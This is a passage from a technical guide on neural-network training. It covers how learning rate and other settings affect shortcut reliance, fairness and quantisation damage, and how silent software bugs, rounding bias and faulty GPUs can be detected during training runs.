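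In a two-class problem, let m be the margin by which the model's score for its preferred class exceeds its score for the other. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is ln(1 + e^(−m)) when the preferred class is right and ln(1 + e^m) when it is wrong. As m grows, the loss on a right answer falls exponentially towards zero, while the loss on a wrong answer grows by about 1 per unit of margin. The next table applies these formulas to a model that uses only the shortcut, on 1,000 examples of which 25 contradict the shortcut.

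| Margin | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Share of total loss from the 25 counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 95% |

At a margin of 5, the 25 counterexamples account for almost the entire loss, as though the dataset contained hundreds of copies of each. Barsbey and colleagues call this an implicit reweighting. They prove that if the model follows the shortcut and its scores grow by a factor of k, the ratio of the two groups' losses grows in proportion to k·e^(αk), where α is the original margin on the examples that fit the shortcut. Some methods for removing shortcuts reweight examples deliberately. They train a first model, assume that its mistakes are mostly counterexamples, and give those examples more weight when training a second model.

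The arithmetic also suggests why step size matters. Each example that fits the shortcut pushes the margin m up with a force of 1/(1 + e^m), and each counterexample pushes it down with a force of 1/(1 + e^(−m)). These forces balance when e^m equals the ratio of fitting examples to counterexamples. With 975 fitting examples and 25 counterexamples, that happens at a margin of ln 39, or about 3.7, where the model is 97.5% confident, which matches how often the colour is right. A run with small steps can settle near this point and memorise individual counterexamples separately. Large steps can overshoot it, after which the counterexamples dominate and reduce the model's reliance on colour. The balance point is higher when counterexamples are rarer. If they make up one in a thousand examples, it is about 6.9, so the model has to become much more confident before the correction starts.

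Three observations support the explanation. Across learning rates and datasets, models did better on the unbiased test if counterexamples had at some point made up a larger share of their batch loss. In one network, the team watched a neuron's reliance on the shortcut build up and then collapse after a single large update. The benefit also arises early. When the learning rate on CIFAR-10 started at 0.1 and later dropped to 0.001, the model got nearly the whole benefit if the drop came after the first 1,000 steps.

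These results don't isolate the cause, because a higher learning rate raises both the loss share and the accuracy and could do so through separate mechanisms. Barsbey and colleagues tested one alternative explanation from earlier work, that high learning rates help by making the losses on the two kinds of example more equal at the end of training. On both Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, the models trained at low rates had more equal losses, which is evidence against that explanation. They describe their own explanation as far from complete.

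### A proof for very small steps

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove what happens at the other extreme. Every example in their model is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so a network must learn to combine them. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, where it is the opposite. The remaining numbers are random. SGD trains both layers of a two-layer network at once, using fresh examples at every step.

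They show that, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the counterexamples. This takes a number of steps proportional to log(d)/η, or slightly fewer for one choice of initial weights. Overall accuracy is then close to 1 − λ, so the held-out score would look excellent. Without the shortcut, a network of this kind could have learned XOR from about as much data.

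In a very short first phase of the run, the sign of each neuron's weight on the third number comes to match the sign of its output weight. The shortcut then grows exponentially. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, so their gradients shrink and little is left to drive the learning of XOR. In the earlier example of 1,000 digits, every example at a margin of zero pushes the network towards the real feature with a force of one half, for a total of 500. By the time the shortcut reaches its balance point at 3.7, the total has fallen to about 49.

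The theorem depends on several assumptions, all of which concern what happens as d grows:

- The learning rate shrinks towards zero, faster than 1/log³(d).
- The fraction of counterexamples also shrinks towards zero, faster than 1/log(d).
- The initial weights are small, and the network is wide enough, with many more than log⁵(d) neurons.
- Each batch holds many more than d·log⁶(d) examples.

This is a run with tiny steps, very large batches and almost no counterexamples. It excludes large learning rates, so it is consistent with the finding that they help. It also leaves too few counterexamples for the reweighting to work. The early growth of the shortcut does not depend on the second assumption, since it also happens with a constant share of counterexamples. For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR with a separate set of neurons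 but retains the shortcut. Ending such a run early because the validation loss has flattened could leave a model that has learned only the shortcut.

### Batch size, weight decay and group fairness

Settings other than the learning rate can also weaken a shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues varied these one at a time on a ResNet-18, and most of them produced a similar range of accuracies. The penalty on large weights in the table is L2 regularisation, which has the same effect as weight decay under plain SGD.

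| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3% to 92.2% | 24.3% to 47.5% |
| Batch size | 68.4% to 90.3% | 26.0% to 46.2% |
| Momentum (averaging of past gradients) | 68.4% to 91.2% | 25.9% to 46.4% |
| Penalty on large weights | 71.7% to 89.7% | 24.2% to 47.1% |

Combining a high learning rate with the penalty worked best on both datasets, reaching 94.3% and 48.3%. The paper lists batch sizes as fractions, but they seem to have run from 100 down to 3, which is smaller than most engineers would use today.

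The evidence that batch size affects real differences between groups of people is much weaker. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained image classifiers on seven datasets with batch sizes from 32 to 1,024. They measured the gap between two groups in each dataset, using accuracy for five of them and AUC, a ranking score, for the two medical ones. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise wavy hair, the gap between men and women stayed between 6.7 and 7.0 points at all batch sizes. On HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images, the gap between younger and older patients varied between 3.8 and 5.8 points, but in no consistent direction and with standard deviations of two to three points between runs. Tan and colleagues conclude that batch size has a minor and inconsistent effect on fairness, and they give weight decay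 a low priority too.

In the same benchmark, the optimiser and its learning rate did matter. The next table compares SGD with AdamW on four of the datasets. It gives overall accuracy, then the gap between groups in points, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Dataset | SGD: accuracy | SGD: gap | AdamW: accuracy | AdamW: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (wavy hair; men and women) | 86.6% | 6.8 (0.3) | 86.5% | 7.7 (0.1) |
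| Facet (visible face; men and women) | 67.6% | 4.3 (1.1) | 67.5% | 6.8 (1.1) |
| FairFace (ethnicity; men and women) | 65.7% | 1.9 (0.3) | 67.1% | 0.6 (0.1) |
| Waterbirds (bird type; two backgrounds) | 85.5% | 3.6 (1.8) | 87.1% | 1.7 (0.9) |

On CelebA and Facet, the two optimisers were almost equally accurate, but AdamW gave the larger fairness gap. Anyone comparing them on accuracy alone would have chosen between them by chance. On FairFace and Waterbirds, AdamW was more accurate and gave the smaller gap. No optimiser was fairest on every dataset, so a setting that is fair on one dataset can't be relied on to be fair on another.

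Differences in set-up probably explain part of the disagreement about batch size. Tan and colleagues started from pretrained weights and never used a batch below 32. Their groups also differ for several reasons at once, such as image quality and unequal numbers, and a mechanism that weakens shortcuts can only reduce the differences that shortcuts cause. They warn that datasets with an artificial shortcut may make bias look easier to fix than it is. Many of the bias-reduction methods they tested improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto matching or mismatched backgrounds, but few improved both on photographs of people. The gains of 20 points or more on coloured digits show that the learning rate can matter a great deal, but a real product may not gain as much.

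*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, by Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), tests whether a fair setting stays fair when the data changes slightly. The team worked with six tables of personal records, such as census and court data. For each table, they inferred several causal diagrams, which show which columns might cause which others, that fit the data equally well. They then generated a slightly different artificial dataset from each diagram. They counted a practice as robust if it had the same effect on fairness in all of these datasets, and many practices did not. For example, removing the gender column from census data reduced the difference in true positive rates between men and women by 0.13 under one diagram and increased it by 0.09 under another.

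Hyperparameters had more stable effects on fairness. The team used a search program to find fair configurations for each dataset, then tested these on the neighbouring datasets. For logistic regression, a simple classifier, the effects were robust to slight changes in the causal diagram. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about neural networks, because the standard loss for logistic regression has a single lowest value, so its settings don't select among many equally good solutions in the way described above. Monjezi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which certain decision-tree hyperparameters, including the number of features considered at each split, consistently introduced unfairness.

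### Training settings and quantisation

Developers often quantise a model after training. In the 8-bit integer format INT8, the software divides the largest magnitude in a row of numbers by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every number in the row to a multiple of that step. If the largest magnitude is 1, the step is about 0.008 and rounding does little harm. If one value is 60 and the rest are still around 1 or less, the step is about 0.47, and every number with a magnitude below about 0.24 becomes zero. A few outliers can therefore make the rest of the row much less precise. Validation loss does not reveal the problem, because engineers normally measure it before quantising.

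By 2023, language models with more than about six billion weights were known to often lose a lot of quality when converted to INT8, but the 176-billion-weight BLOOM lost much less than OPT-175B. Some researchers regarded the loss as an unavoidable effect of size. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) tested whether training settings could explain the difference between models. They trained six-billion-weight models from scratch for up to 75,000 steps, varying the settings in a controlled way, and converted both the weights and the activations (the numbers that layers pass to each other) to INT8. They measured the average percentage loss in performance on eight language tasks.

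Quantisation lowered the score by 0.09% when the model had been trained with a weight decay of 0.1, and by 1.36% when the weight decay was 0.001. The models had performed similarly before quantisation, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the difference. Clipping the gradient reduced the damage when weight decay was low, and more dropout increased it. Models trained in FP16 lost more than those trained in BF16, and the loss was 1.73% for FP16 with a weight decay of 0.01. BLOOM, which was trained in BF16, and OPT, which was trained in FP16, fit this pattern. With the best settings, a model with 52 billion weights lost only about a quarter of a percent.

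These differences are small, but each is between a model and a quantised copy of itself, so variation between seeds distorts them less than it would an ordinary benchmark comparison. Models with 410 million weights showed very little degradation, so Ahmadian and colleagues had to move up to six billion to study the effect. A sweep on small stand-in models could therefore miss it. The differences between number formats appeared early in training, so engineers can quantise an early checkpoint instead of waiting for the run to end.

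The work is now mainly of historical interest for its numbers. It used 8 bits, whereas many developers now use 4, and it did not vary the learning rate. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, looked at how the damage depends on the amount of data and the size of the model. They fitted a formula to hundreds of small pretraining runs, with models of up to 1.7 billion weights and up to 26 billion tokens. The increase in loss caused by quantising the weights after training is:

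```
δ = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c)
```

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights in the model and P the number of bits per weight after quantisation. C, a, b and c are positive constants fitted to the runs. Quantisation damages larger models less, and each bit removed multiplies the damage by e^(1/c). Surprisingly, D^a is in the numerator, which means that the damage is greater when a model has trained on more data. If a were 0.5, four times the data would double the damage. One intuitive reading is that a model trained for longer stores more information in each weight, so rounding destroys more of it.

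More data also improves the model before quantisation, by an amount that shrinks as D grows. In the usual formula for language models, the part of the loss that depends on data is B/D^β, where B and β are again fitted constants. The loss of the quantised model is lowest where the two effects balance:

```
β·B / D^(β+1) = a · C · D^(a−1) · e^(−P/c) / N^b
```

Beyond that amount of data, further pretraining makes the quantised model worse even though the validation loss of the original keeps falling. Solving for D shows that this amount increases with the number of weights and the number of bits kept. The K2 Team trained on almost 700 tokens per weight, and at that ratio the formula would give serious reason for concern about very low-bit use. But the team's model has nearly 20 times as many weights as the largest model used to fit the formula, so the formula may not apply to it.

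Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) dispute that the amount of training data is the main cause of quantisation error. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, they tracked this error through the published checkpoints of open models with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. They found that once the learning rate starts to decay, the validation loss falls while the quantisation error rises, largely regardless of how much data the model has been trained on by then. Under a cosine schedule, the learning rate falls throughout the run while the token count rises, so their effects are easy to confuse. A schedule that holds the rate constant and lowers it only at the end separates the two effects.

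The team also trained its own models on up to 100 billion tokens and showed that changes to the training settings, including a higher learning rate, can reduce the quantisation error. This suggests that the formula's dependence on data reflects particular training recipes rather than a general law. The formula may still hold for anyone who keeps the same recipe and trains for longer.

It is less certain why learning-rate decay should matter. One plausible reason is that lower rates let the weights settle into narrower valleys, where a small rounding error raises the loss more, as in the simple example of curvature. The shortcut experiments support this indirectly, because removing units and rounding weights are different changes but both test how well a model tolerates damage. Barsbey and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the units in their networks and measured how much accuracy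 remained, on a scale where 1 means that no accuracy was lost. For a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, the score ranged from 0.25 to 0.77 across the learning rates, and higher rates did better.

### What to record in a tuning sweep

Each run in a sweep should store the whole learning-rate schedule, including warmup and decay, because the peak learning rate alone does not determine how much the model relies on shortcuts or how much error quantisation adds. The reduction in shortcut reliance came from roughly the first thousand steps in one experiment, while quantisation error rose as the learning rate decayed at the end of training. Each run should also store the batch size and the exact form of weight decay, since both change the effect of a given learning rate.

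Along with the validation loss, the team needs to record accuracy for each group that matters and on counterexamples to any shortcut it can think of, such as lesions without ink. A few hundred labelled counterexamples are enough to find large problems. With 400 cases and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is two percentage points, so a 20-point difference between settings would be unmistakable. If the team can also label counterexamples in the training data, it can log their share of the loss during the early steps. A share that never rises suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model still relies on the shortcut.

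Several group scores then have to lead to one choice. Tan and colleagues use a simple rule. They note the best accuracy that any run achieved for each group, treat the combination as an ideal point, and choose the run closest to it:

```
distance = √[ (best₁ − acc₁)² + (best₂ − acc₂)² ]
```

Suppose the best accuracies are 90% for a large group and 80% for a small one that makes up 5% of the data. Run A scores 90% and 70%, and run B scores 87% and 78%. Run A has the higher overall accuracy, 89.0% against 86.6%, but the rule selects run B because its distance from the ideal point is 3.6, compared with 10 for run A. The rule gives both groups equal weight whatever their size, and the team should make that value judgement knowingly. When Tan and colleagues chose ordinary models this way after a thorough sweep, the results often matched those of methods designed to reduce bias.

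To test the effect of quantisation, the team should convert the leading candidates to the format it plans to release and record the score before and after conversion. It should do this shortly before the learning rate decays and again at the end of training, on models large enough to show the effect. It should also train these candidates with more than one seed.

If two settings still tie on validation loss and there is no time for further tests, the evidence on both shortcuts and quantisation favours the higher learning rate. That rate should be below the highest one that trained stably in the sweep, because a rate at the edge of stability on a small model may cause loss spikes or divergence in the full run.

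## Checking the training code for errors that raise no alarm

A silent training error is a software fault that makes training go wrong without a crash, a warning or an obvious change in the metrics. If the program averages the loss wrongly or skips part of the data, a sweep will pick the settings that work best with that fault present. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, examined 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, a popular interface to the TensorFlow library, and found 77 silent bugs that developers could reproduce. In one, a toy model's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% when its user saved and reloaded it.

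### Why a wrong gradient can still lower the loss

Let g be the true gradient and w the gradient that a faulty program computes. With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate η, one step changes the loss by about:

```
change in loss ≈ −η · (g · w) = −η · |g| · |w| · cos(angle between g and w)
```

The loss therefore falls whenever the angle is below 90 degrees. If w has the right length but points 60 degrees away from g, the loss still falls half as fast as it should. An engineer who has never seen the correct curve has no reason to suspect a bug, and may raise the learning rate instead.

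Some faults stop part of the model from learning, which has the same effect as setting some entries of the gradient to zero. The dot product g · w of the correct gradient g and the faulty gradient w is then the sum of the squares of the remaining entries, which can't be negative. The other layers keep learning and partly compensate for those that don't.

AdamW also makes errors in the scale of the gradient hard to see. If a program multiplies a weight's gradient by ten at every step, both m̂ and √v̂ grow tenfold and their ratio barely changes, so the weight moves almost as it should. The error matters only if the factor varies between steps or examples, if it affects gradient clipping, or if someone later switches to an optimiser that doesn't rescale the gradient.

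### Where silent errors arise

Jiang and colleagues, who described the BLOOM-176B fault, collected 88 silent errors with known causes, most of them from GitHub. User code and training frameworks each accounted for 32%, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, compilers for 8%, and other causes for 4%. The collection probably under-represents the errors that are hardest to see, because somebody had to notice, diagnose and write up each one. The table gives an example for each of the main places in the software where such errors arise. All but the first are errors that Jiang and colleagues reproduced.

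| Place | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loss averaging | The software averages the means of unequal groups of tokens | Some tokens count more than others |
| Data loading | An input processor returns only the first item of each batch | The model never sees most of the data |
| Communication between chips | User code bypasses the wrapper that synchronises gradients | Copies of the model drift apart |
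| Compiler | The compiler reuses old code after conditions have changed | The model stops learning |
| Number format | A faulty code conversion ignores the chosen precision | Training runs in the wrong format |

The data-loading example comes from the software for Pixtral, a model that processes images and text. With a batch size of 16, such a fault would keep one example from each batch and discard the other 15. The loss would still fall, because the remaining examples are genuine. In another case, several parallel data-loading processes shared a random seed and fetched identical data. Engineers can catch both faults by logging an identifier for every example that reaches the model, then counting the distinct identifiers in the first few hundred steps.

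### The gradient-accumulation error of 2024

A large batch often doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, so gradient accumulation splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients, and updates the weights once at the end. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* describes four micro-batches of eight examples, which make an effective batch of 32. The update should be the same as if the GPU had processed all 32 at once. In October 2024, developers realised that several widely used libraries were producing a different update when training language models.

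The loss for a language model is normally the mean over all the tokens that count, which excludes padding (filler that makes texts in a batch equally long). The libraries instead took the mean within each micro-batch and then averaged those means. Suppose that one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0:

```
correct mean:   (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.10
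mean of means:  (2.0 + 1.0) / 2             = 1.50
```

Each token should have a weight of 1/100. Taking the mean of the micro-batch means instead gives each token in the short micro-batch a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long one a weight of 1/180, so a token in the short micro-batch counts nine times as much. In general, this error multiplies a token's correct weight by the average number of tokens per micro-batch, divided by the number of tokens in that token's micro-batch.

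Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by a developer of fine-tuning software, reports training with 16 sequences per update, split in different ways. Splitting the batch into more pieces always gave a higher training loss. In principle, splitting can also lower the computed loss. If the short micro-batch in the example had a loss of 1.0 and the long one 2.0, the mean of means would be 1.50, below the correct mean of 1.90. Short texts probably tend to have a higher loss per token because the model has less preceding text to predict from, which would explain the increase.

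The two averages agree if every micro-batch has the same number of counted tokens, so the error largely spares pretraining on equal-length blocks of text and image classifiers with one label per image. It matters most when fine-tuning uses small micro-batches and answers of very different lengths. If each micro-batch holds one answer, a 10-token answer has as much total influence as a 1,000-token one. The model then learns more from short answers and less from long ones, such as proofs or programs, than its developers intended.

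Giving every answer equal weight can be reasonable, but here the weighting depended on how an engineer had split the batch to fit the available memory, so two people with the same data and nominal batch size could train towards different goals. To test whether this changed the model, Unsloth trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. As the number of micro-batches grew, the distance between the adapter's weights and those from full-batch training rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286. Unsloth attributes only 0.0068 to ordinary rounding. The error therefore affected the weights, but these figures don't measure how much it changed the answers of finished models.

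According to Unsloth, someone first noticed the problem in 2021. The corrected code sums the loss over all tokens and divides by the number of counted tokens in the whole batch, so it must load every micro-batch and count its tokens before computing the first loss. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), published a day after Unsloth's report, announced this change for the default loss of its most popular models, with the others to follow. It also announced an option for users to supply their own loss function.

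In *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), muellerzr of Hugging Face reproduced the error on a model with 135 million weights. After the correction, the loss with and without gradient accumulation agreed to about five decimal places. He also found the same error when several GPUs share a batch, because each GPU counts only its own tokens. An exact correction requires the GPUs to exchange their counts, which takes time. Without this exchange, the results were still much closer than before.

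Anyone can test for this error by processing one batch whole and then in pieces, from the same weights and with dropout off. The two gradients should match except for rounding. The texts in the batch have to differ in length, because the faulty code passes the test when all lengths are equal.

### How BLOOM-176B's layers drifted apart

BLOOM was far too large for one GPU. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports that training ran on 384 A100 GPUs, with 32 spares, for about three and a half months, from March to July 2022. BLOOM's developers used tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers across GPUs. It left the small LayerNorm layers whole, and their copies drifted apart. These layers keep the numbers passing through the network in a standard range, and they made up less than 1% of the model's weights.

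A bug in BF16Optimizer, part of Microsoft's DeepSpeed library, clipped gradients only on the first GPU. If the limit is 1 and the gradient's overall size is 4, clipping cuts the gradient to a quarter, so the first GPU's copy of the weights would receive a quarter of the gradient that the other copies received. An optimiser like AdamW would cancel this factor if it were constant, but clipping applies only at steps with a large gradient, so the running averages for the copies differed and the weights gradually became different.

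The loss looked normal because it accurately measured the model in its split form, which the software used for both training and evaluation. A longer validation test would have looked normal too.

The fault took ten days to detect. Jiang and colleagues give two figures for the repair that don't quite match: nine additional days to merge the weights and limit the damage, and 12 days to diagnose and resolve the problem. In their small reproduction, merging did more harm as the number of steps grew, so earlier detection would probably have made the repair easier. Comparing the LayerNorm copies at every checkpoint would have exposed the fault with little extra work, if someone had thought to do it.

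### Inferring rules from sound runs

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to find such rules automatically. They call them training invariants, meaning statements that should hold throughout a sound run. The software infers them in four steps:

1. It runs a sound training program and records function calls, changes to the model and optimiser, and context such as the step number and the GPU. For arrays of numbers, it stores only a hash, a short fingerprint that shows whether two arrays are identical.
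2. It generates candidate rules from five templates. Two values stay equal, one event always happens during another, certain calls occur in a fixed order, a call's arguments always match or always differ, or a call's output meets some constraint.
3. It searches the records for every case in which a candidate rule held or failed.
4. It looks for a condition that is true in all the cases where the rule held and in none where it failed. If it finds none, it discards the rule.

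The last step matters for BLOOM because a filter that kept only mostly true rules would have deleted the rule that weights should be equal across GPUs. That rule failed 38 times for every time it held, because tensor parallelism splits most layers. TrainCheck found that the rule holds for weights labelled as unsplit. It inferred this from a two-GPU run of an example program that didn't use the faulty optimiser. In a reproduction of the BLOOM fault, clipping began in the second training step, and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third.

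Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real errors that they had reproduced, and it caught 18 within one training step. It missed one that ended training too early and one that corrupted a saved checkpoint. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size together caught two of the 20, both cases in which the model had stopped learning altogether. TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries, and developers had fixed three of the bugs by publication.

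One of the new bugs arose when a user created the optimiser before wrapping the model for use on several GPUs. The wrapper replaced the model's weights with new ones, so the optimiser was updating weights that the model no longer used. TrainCheck raised 100 alarms in this case, 52 of them genuine. Most of the others were easy to dismiss, such as alarms that the program lacked a component found only in the example model. The checks typically slowed training by less than 2%, though very small models took up to 1.6 times as long.

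Rules inferred from example runs are reliable only if those runs are correct. In 2024, the official examples of many libraries probably contained the gradient-accumulation error, so rules inferred from them would have treated the wrong average as normal. The hashes can show that two arrays differ, but not by how much or whether the values are correct.

### Comparing a distributed run with a simple one

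A different group, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, check the values themselves. Their method requires a simple version of the training program that runs on one GPU, usually with a smaller model. TTrace gives this reference program and the distributed program the same initial weights and data, runs each for one step, and reassembles the distributed pieces. It then compares the inputs, outputs and gradients of each part of the model:

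```
relative error = ‖reference − distributed‖ / ‖reference‖
```

The double bars denote the size of an array, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The error is never exactly zero, because splitting a sum across GPUs changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. To find out how much difference to expect, TTrace reruns the reference program with its inputs changed by about one rounding error. TTrace shows that, under certain assumptions, normal rounding error grows only in proportion to the number of layers. For two bugs plotted in the paper, the relative error was roughly 100 times the rounding error of the number format, while the error in correct programs stayed close to it.

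An error in one layer can make every later layer look wrong. To locate the fault, TTrace repeats the comparison but overwrites each layer's inputs with the same values in both programs, so an error can't spread from one layer to the next.

The team tested TTrace on software related to Megatron-LM, a widely used framework for training large models. TTrace found all 11 known bugs the team had reproduced and three new ones. Of the 14, eight were wrong computations, four were wrong communications between GPUs, and two were missing communications. One of the new bugs was similar to BLOOM's: the software failed to synchronise the gradients of LayerNorm weights. Another bug selected the wrong entries when converting tokens to numbers. TTrace found it in 54 seconds, while the training loss took 4,000 steps, or six hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the correct curve by 3%.

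A one-step comparison will miss faults triggered by conditions that arise later in training. For example, it would have missed BLOOM's fault unless the gradient exceeded the clipping limit in that step. Engineers can lower the limit for the test so that clipping takes effect immediately. The comparison will also miss a mistake that both programs contain, so the reference program shouldn't share the code being tested.

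### Compiler bugs and library updates

Correct code can still produce wrong results when a compiler rewrites it to run faster. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines such errors in torch.compile, PyTorch's built-in compiler. Of 296 high-priority PyTorch bug reports in the year to April 2025, 57 concerned wrong results from this compiler, almost as many as concerned compiler crashes. One such bug stopped the language model OLMo from converging. The problem was visible in the loss curve, but the curve didn't show that the compiler was the cause.

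Li and colleagues then analysed 116 confirmed bugs of this kind. About 38% arose in translating mathematical operations, 34% in managing memory, and 20% in working out what the user's program does. The most common specific cause, at 22%, involved overwriting an array in place. The compiler can fail to track that two variables share memory, so a change to one does not appear in the other.

Five existing compiler-testing tools together found only 33.8% of the bugs in Li and colleagues' benchmark, and none of the bugs in how the compiler works out what the program does. Such bugs often depend on ordinary Python operations around the model, which the tools didn't vary. Li and colleagues used a language model to modify existing test programs in ways that resembled past bugs, and found 23 new bugs. PyTorch developers confirmed all 23 and marked 14 as high priority.

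Among its 20 reproduced errors, TrainCheck caught one bug in torch.compile, the one in which the model stopped learning. But its way of recording function calls interferes with the compiler, so it can't analyse the optimised code. Engineers can also run a few steps from the same checkpoint with the same data, once with the compiler on and once with it off, and compare the gradients. The comparison needs a tolerance like TTrace's, because even a correct compiler may change the order of addition.

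Library updates create a similar risk. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026) describes a team that maintains its own version of torchtitan, a PyTorch training library, and merged 46 updates from the original in seven weeks. After each update, the team runs the same 50 training steps and requires the loss, gradient size and peak memory use to match a stored baseline exactly. If anything differs, they search the changes for the cause. They also keep the tokeniser and data files at fixed versions, because newly downloaded data would break the match. This test catches much smaller differences than comparing loss curves by eye, but it only shows that the update changed nothing in those 50 steps, and it misses any bug already in the baseline.

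### What quick tests of a model miss

Some tools test a model before any training run starts. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents one that performs 18 checks on a single batch, typically in about a second. One check takes a training step and looks for weights that should have changed but didn't. Another compares the initial loss with ln C (about 2.3 for ten classes), the loss expected from a classifier that gives all C classes equal probability. A third replaces one example in the batch and checks that the outputs for the others stay the same. This last check found a bug in a published image model, whose prediction for one image depended on the other images in the batch.

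Gwardys inserted bugs of 17 kinds into 191 models from families that he hadn't used while developing his tool, and it detected 78% of the bugs. An older set of checks detected 40%, and a tool that monitors training detected 48%. However, Gwardys's tool could test for only three of 28 real bugs that other researchers had reproduced from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and only three of 18 errors from TrainCheck's public collection. It caught all of these that he could adapt for the test. The bugs it couldn't test for involved parts such as the training loop, communication between GPUs or the compiler, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover.

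The 78% detection rate therefore applies to the kinds of bug that the checks target, not to silent training errors in general. A one-second test is still worth running on every change to the model code, but passing it is almost no evidence that the code for training the model on many GPUs is correct.

### When rounding errs in one direction

A program without bugs can also accumulate numerical errors. Rounding is normally harmless because upward and downward errors largely cancel, but the errors add up if most of them are in the same direction.

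Suppose a program rounds 10,000 numbers, spread evenly between 1 and 2, to BF16 and then adds them exactly. Neighbouring BF16 values in this range are about 0.0078 apart, so rounding to the nearest value gives errors between −0.0039 and +0.0039, with a standard deviation of about 0.0023. The total error is typically around 0.0023 × √10,000, or 0.23. If the program always rounds down, the average error is −0.0039 and the total is about −39, which is 170 times as large. The gap widens with more operations, because the total error grows in proportion to their number when errors are one-sided, but only with its square root when they are random.

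Rounding to the nearest value also produces one-sided errors if the same numbers recur. The number 1.003 always rounds down to 1 in BF16, so 10,000 copies produce a total error of −30. The earlier example of a weight of 1 that never moves in BF16 is an extreme case, in which rounding removes every small update.

The same distinction applies to gradients. Batch noise pushes a weight in random directions, but a consistent rounding error pushes it the same way at every step. Let σ be the size of the noise in a weight's gradient and b the size of the consistent error. If we ignore the true gradient and weight decay, AdamW moves the weight over T steps by roughly:

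```
from noise:             η · √T
from consistent error:  η · T · b/σ
```

A consistent error of size b per step adds up to more than random noise of size σ after (σ/b)² steps. If the error is 1% of the noise, that takes 10,000 steps, so a short trial run would look normal. In practice, the true gradient corrects the weight wherever the loss is steep, and weight decay gradually erases old errors. The danger is greatest for weights whose drift barely affects the loss at first.

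Attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens, is an obvious place to look for this problem because it adds up long lists of products. Most developers compute it with specialised software such as FlashAttention. TTrace notes that such software has low-precision formats built in, so engineers can't just rerun it in FP32 to see the effect of rounding. They need a separate, slower implementation of attention for the comparison.

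TTrace's own measure won't reveal a small consistent error, because it discards the sign of each difference and allows any difference the size of normal rounding. A better test is to run both implementations on inputs from a late checkpoint and average the signed differences. If a million differences are independent and their average is 1% of their standard deviation, that average is ten standard errors from zero, too far to be plausibly due to chance.

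One remedy is to keep the affected sums in FP32. Another is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the average correct. It would round 1.003 up to 1.0078 about 38% of the time and down to 1 otherwise. This adds noise to each operation, but the errors no longer accumulate in one direction.

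## Detecting faulty chips during the run

Correct training code can still produce a wrong model if a faulty chip miscalculates without raising an error, which is called silent data corruption (SDC). SDC is rare on any one chip, but large runs use thousands of chips for weeks. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored training jobs at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 defective GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. At that rate, a run the size of Olmo 3's (1,024 GPUs for 56 days) would average about 0.7 incidents.

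Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as a training loss of NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation). Thirteen incidents occurred in the first half of the period and five in the second, after engineers had removed many of the defective GPUs. A cluster that nobody has screened this way may therefore have a higher incident rate.

### How a chip returns a wrong number

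Most GPU memory uses error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data so that the hardware can typically correct one flipped bit and detect two. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that ECC protects stored numbers but not the circuits that calculate new ones. If a faulty multiplier returns 7 for 2 × 3, the memory stores the 7 and ECC detects no error.

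In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Clock speeds, temperatures and status registers looked the same as on healthy GPUs, and ECC error counts were unrelated to the wrong results. The vendor's analysis suggests that long, intensive use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. The timing fits this explanation, since only 25% of the cases appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared about a year after it.

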